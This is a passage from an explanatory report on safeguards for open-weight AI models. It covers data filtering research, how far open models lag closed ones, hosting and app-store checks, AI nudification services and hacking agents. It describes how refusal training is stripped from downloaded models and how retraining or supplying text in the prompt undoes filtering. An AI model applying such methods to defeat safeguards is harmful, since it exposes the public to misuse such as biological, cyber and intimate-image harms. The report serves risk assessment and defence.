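| Distribution | Mail servers | Unaffected |
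| Distribution | Platforms' matching, classifiers and removal | Unaffected, except for labels that rely on the generator's marks |
| Distribution | Payment networks | Unaffected |
| Point of use | Banks, shops and other receiving services | Unaffected |
| Point of use | DNA suppliers | Unaffected |

"Unaffected" means the check doesn't depend on who ran the model. A mail server may still receive more fraudulent messages, since a fraudster with a private model can generate as many as their computer can handle.

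Refusal training is easy to remove from a downloaded model, and people who lack the skill to do this can download a copy with it already removed.

Safety training can also wear off by accident when someone retrains a model for a special task. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared eight public relatives of a small Llama model with the version that had received safety training. On tests of harmful requests, the eight scored 4.9 percentage points worse on average. This overstates the accidental loss, because one of them never had the safety training and at least one had it deliberately removed. In a second family of models, the average safety score didn't fall. Han and Takahashi also built a small add-on that recovered about 55% of the Llama family's average loss across all their tests. The add-on could help a company that wants a safer model, but a hostile user won't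 install it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A developer's filter can keep an ability from people who would misuse it only until an open-weight model has the same ability. Open-weight models now catch up within months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days they took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

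Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI compares the May gap to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

The lag may be longer for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, released in June, on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated attacks. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight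 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different measure.

If these lags persist, filters on the best closed models give defenders roughly three to seven months before similar abilities become available without filters. Defenders can use that time to repair software or improve the checks that will remain. But the lags describe past models, and AISI warns that they don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability it observed in two closed models in April.

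### *Deep Ignorance* and the filtering of training data

Keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data is the hardest safeguard inside a model to undo, because an attacker then has to teach the model that material. Casper and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has absorbed it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, a study that first appeared in August 2025, tested this idea. They chose biology that is relevant to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, and filtered it out in two stages:

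1. Software searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms typical of the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, roughly nine in ten, went straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier judged the remaining documents and removed those it considered likely to be about the unwanted subject.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only the filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8–9% of the documents. The weak filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed about 5%.

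On about 1,200 multiple-choice questions about the subject, the best filtered models did little better than guessing. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss on tests of unrelated abilities. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that co-led the work, adds in its plainer account, *Deep Ignorance*, that the strong filter slightly lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge, while the weak filter had no notable effect.

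O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by retraining them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models improved but remained worse than the unfiltered one. Other researchers have needed only several hundred steps or fewer to undo safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles also broke the added safeguards that O'Brien's team tested, but it didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

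Filtering was much less useful when a user supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. An agent with web access could find such passages itself. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal calculations when they concern the forbidden subject, largely prevented models from using the supplied text. But no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied text.

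O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a capable attacker. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. Obtaining the text may be the greater obstacle, because the dataset O'Brien and colleagues used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make.

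Filtering training data also works only for some harms. It can remove specialised facts, which a model learns from a small share of the data. Earlier attempts to make models less toxic by filtering were less successful. Filtering would not help against fraudulent emails either, because writing them takes the same skills as writing honest ones.

### Stronger filters and cheap attacks in 2026

Later studies have improved on this method, but they used small models and harmless subjects in place of dangerous ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as the unwanted subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which keeps more of the useful text. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared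 with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both methods became more effective as models grew.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered out medical documents, and they repeatedly trained the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed text. At about one billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match the unfiltered model on medicine, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text.

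Maiwald and colleagues studied models trained on protein sequences, which biologists usually release with open weights and which could help someone design a dangerous virus. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and then measured the cost of restoring what the models had lost. For the largest model, with three billion parameters, the computing cost at most about $80. The removed sequences came from a public database, so an attacker would not need to pay experts to assemble them. Filtering therefore offers more protection when the removed data is hard to obtain.

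*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes training a model so that its knowledge of sensitive subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity, is stored in separate modules. A developer could publish the model without those modules and keep the complete version for vetted customers. In tests on models with up to five billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the training data. This would let a virologist use the knowledge without making it available to everyone, but the virologist would again need the developer's permission.

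### Hosting sites, cloud providers and app stores

People have to get open weights from somewhere, and the largest models need expensive machines. Both needs create places for new checks.

Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese site ModelScope offer model weights for download. Tse and colleagues describe such sites, and the companies that build products on the models, as the main remaining places for identity checks and monitoring. A hosting site can identify uploaders, require an account for downloads and delete versions adapted for abuse. It can see how the uploader describes a model and how many people have downloaded it, but not how those people use it.

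Deleting an adapted version of a model can matter because few people could make one themselves. A skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. If the large sites delete that version, the team keeps its copy, but ordinary users have to look harder for one. The sites' control is incomplete because people can share copies privately, and Tse and colleagues note that limits on a model's use don't reliably carry over when somebody uploads an altered version.

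The largest open-weight models require more computing power than most people own, so many users rent it. A cloud provider usually knows who its customers are and can close their accounts. If it runs the model as a service, it can also filter requests and answers, much as a developer would. If it only rents out machines, it normally doesn't inspect what customers do with them. Checks by cloud providers also become less effective over time, as people become able to run more capable models on their own hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less before.

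Many people use open-weight models through an app built by someone else. Apple and Google can remove such an app from their stores regardless of which model it uses, but a website doesn't need their approval.

### AI nudification from the model to the victim

AI nudification uses a model to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Grok did this with a model its developer could restrict at any time. Many other services use open-weight image models, so preventing the harm depends largely on companies other than the model's developer.

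The developer of a base model can leave nude pictures out of the training data. Stability AI filtered them out more strictly for Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image model that it released in November 2022. Users complained, and the company loosened the filter in the next version a few weeks later. Earlier versions remained available, so anyone who disliked the filter could keep using them.

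The next step is adaptation, in which people retrain an image model to produce nudity or imitate a particular person. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models that imitate identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. Civitai, which hosted most of them, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The ban made the models harder to find on Civitai but didn't remove them from circulation, as 404 Media later found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

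Most customers of nudification services upload a photograph to a website or app and never handle a model themselves. In 2025, Indicator examined 85 nudification websites, which together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 54 used Google's sign-in system. Hundreds of developers can adapt models, but the services built on those models often rely on the same few suppliers.

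App stores are also suppliers of this kind. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported finding 55 nudification apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Both companies removed many of them. The stores already reviewed apps and had rules against such apps, so their presence points to weak enforcement. But some were general image editors, and a reviewer might not discover that they could create nude images without testing for it.

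Payment companies can act against services that charge for the pictures. *Click Trajectories* found that a few banks handled most payments for goods advertised by spam, and the same reasoning applies here. Civitai's change of policy suggests that this pressure can work on a business that wants to keep accepting card payments. It can't affect someone who makes pictures at home for nothing, and a website can switch to cryptocurrency if its customers are willing to use it.

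Social platforms can refuse ads for nudification apps and delete the pictures that the apps' customers post. In June 2025, Meta sued a Hong Kong company, accusing it of repeatedly evading Meta's ad review to promote such apps. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act lets a victim have a picture removed, but she has to know that it exists, and she may not know if people are sharing it in a private chat.

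The EU's AI Act has banned AI nudification apps since 2 December 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated sexual images of children. Companies that break the Act's prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the ban concerns what a service does, it applies whether the service uses an open or a closed model. Regulators will find it harder to stop anonymous operators abroad or a person running an adapted model on a home computer, and in those cases they still need help from hosting companies, app stores and platforms.

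The ban is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect, and there is little evidence about which of the other measures reduces use most. Bengio and colleagues report that the misuse of AI for intimate images is well documented, but systematic data on its frequency and severity is limited. The clearest results come from services that stopped operating, entirely or in one country. In November 2025, Australia's online safety regulator announced that a company behind some of the most popular nudification services had blocked Australian users after enforcement action. The services had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. In May 2025, MrDeepFakes, a leading website for sexual deepfakes, closed after a company withdrew a service the site depended on.

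Both cases ended access to something many people were using, but neither shows how many of them went elsewhere. They suggest that acting against large services and their suppliers affects more users at once than trying to remove copies of a model. If someone is determined to run the model privately, the remaining checks apply only once the picture reaches a platform or another person.

### Agents without a permission gate

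Permission gates and sandboxes are software outside the model, so they work with open-weight agents too. But a person who runs an agent on their own computer can leave both out.

When someone runs an open-weight model themselves, the remaining checks are mainly at the service that receives the agent's action, which can still enforce its own permissions and limits. If the person rents a machine, the cloud provider may also notice abuse. A signed mandate from the customer helps only when the agent has strayed from the customer's wishes, because a fraudster can sign a mandate for exactly the purchase that the agent makes.

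Hacking is harder to stop this way because the attacker exploits flaws in the receiving system itself. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Each fix was public but had not yet reached users in an update. The model succeeded for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. No check on the model's developer would help once the weights are out, but a software maker can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

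Open models don't yet complete every kind of attack. In one of AISI's simulations, an agent had to complete 32 steps to take over a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a closed model released in February until about step 11 and then stalled. The simulated network had no staff or software defending it, so a well-protected company might stop the same agent earlier. One GLM-5.2 run cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for the closed model.

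### Weighing the benefits of openness

Open release also brings benefits, some of which make the surviving checks stronger. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to another company. An organisation can keep using a version that works for it, because the developer can't change or withdraw the copy. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal.

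Open-weight models also help safety researchers. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study how the missing knowledge affects a model's internal workings. Outsiders can also test an open model in ways that a developer's public service wouldn't allow, and check the developer's claims about it.

Free safety classifiers are another benefit. Companies that use a hosted model often get filters with it, whereas anyone who builds an app on an open model has to add their own. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) surveys the filters that developers can use. A small platform that couldn't afford to train a classifier can download one and apply it to everything its users post, including the output of models that have no filters. However, a classifier that suits one task may fail at another, as Qwen3Guard did in the permission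 tests by Jing and colleagues. François and colleagues also found too few safety tests for languages other than English and for material other than text.

Some people compare open models with security tools that both attackers and defenders can use. Security experts generally think that publishing such tools helps defenders more, partly because attackers would often get them anyway. The comparison is reasonable for software, where a company can send a fix to millions of computers within days. It is weaker for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer.

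The balance also depends on what people can already download. A model well behind the best open ones adds little risk, whereas the first open model with a dangerous ability may add a lot. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to compare each new model with existing tools, and to assume that a skilled attacker will remove its safeguards. They recommend stricter limits for an open model than for a closed one with the same abilities. They also cite a warning by Bengio and colleagues that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up, even if each looks acceptable.

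Under their framework, a developer should suspend the release of a model whose risks are unacceptable. If the risks are tolerable, it can release the model in stages, for example to vetted researchers first. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to security partners for testing, then to other customers through its own service, and finally as published weights. Epoch AI's tests showed that GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox despite the staged release, but the stages gave the partners a chance to find such abilities while Z.AI could still withhold the weights.
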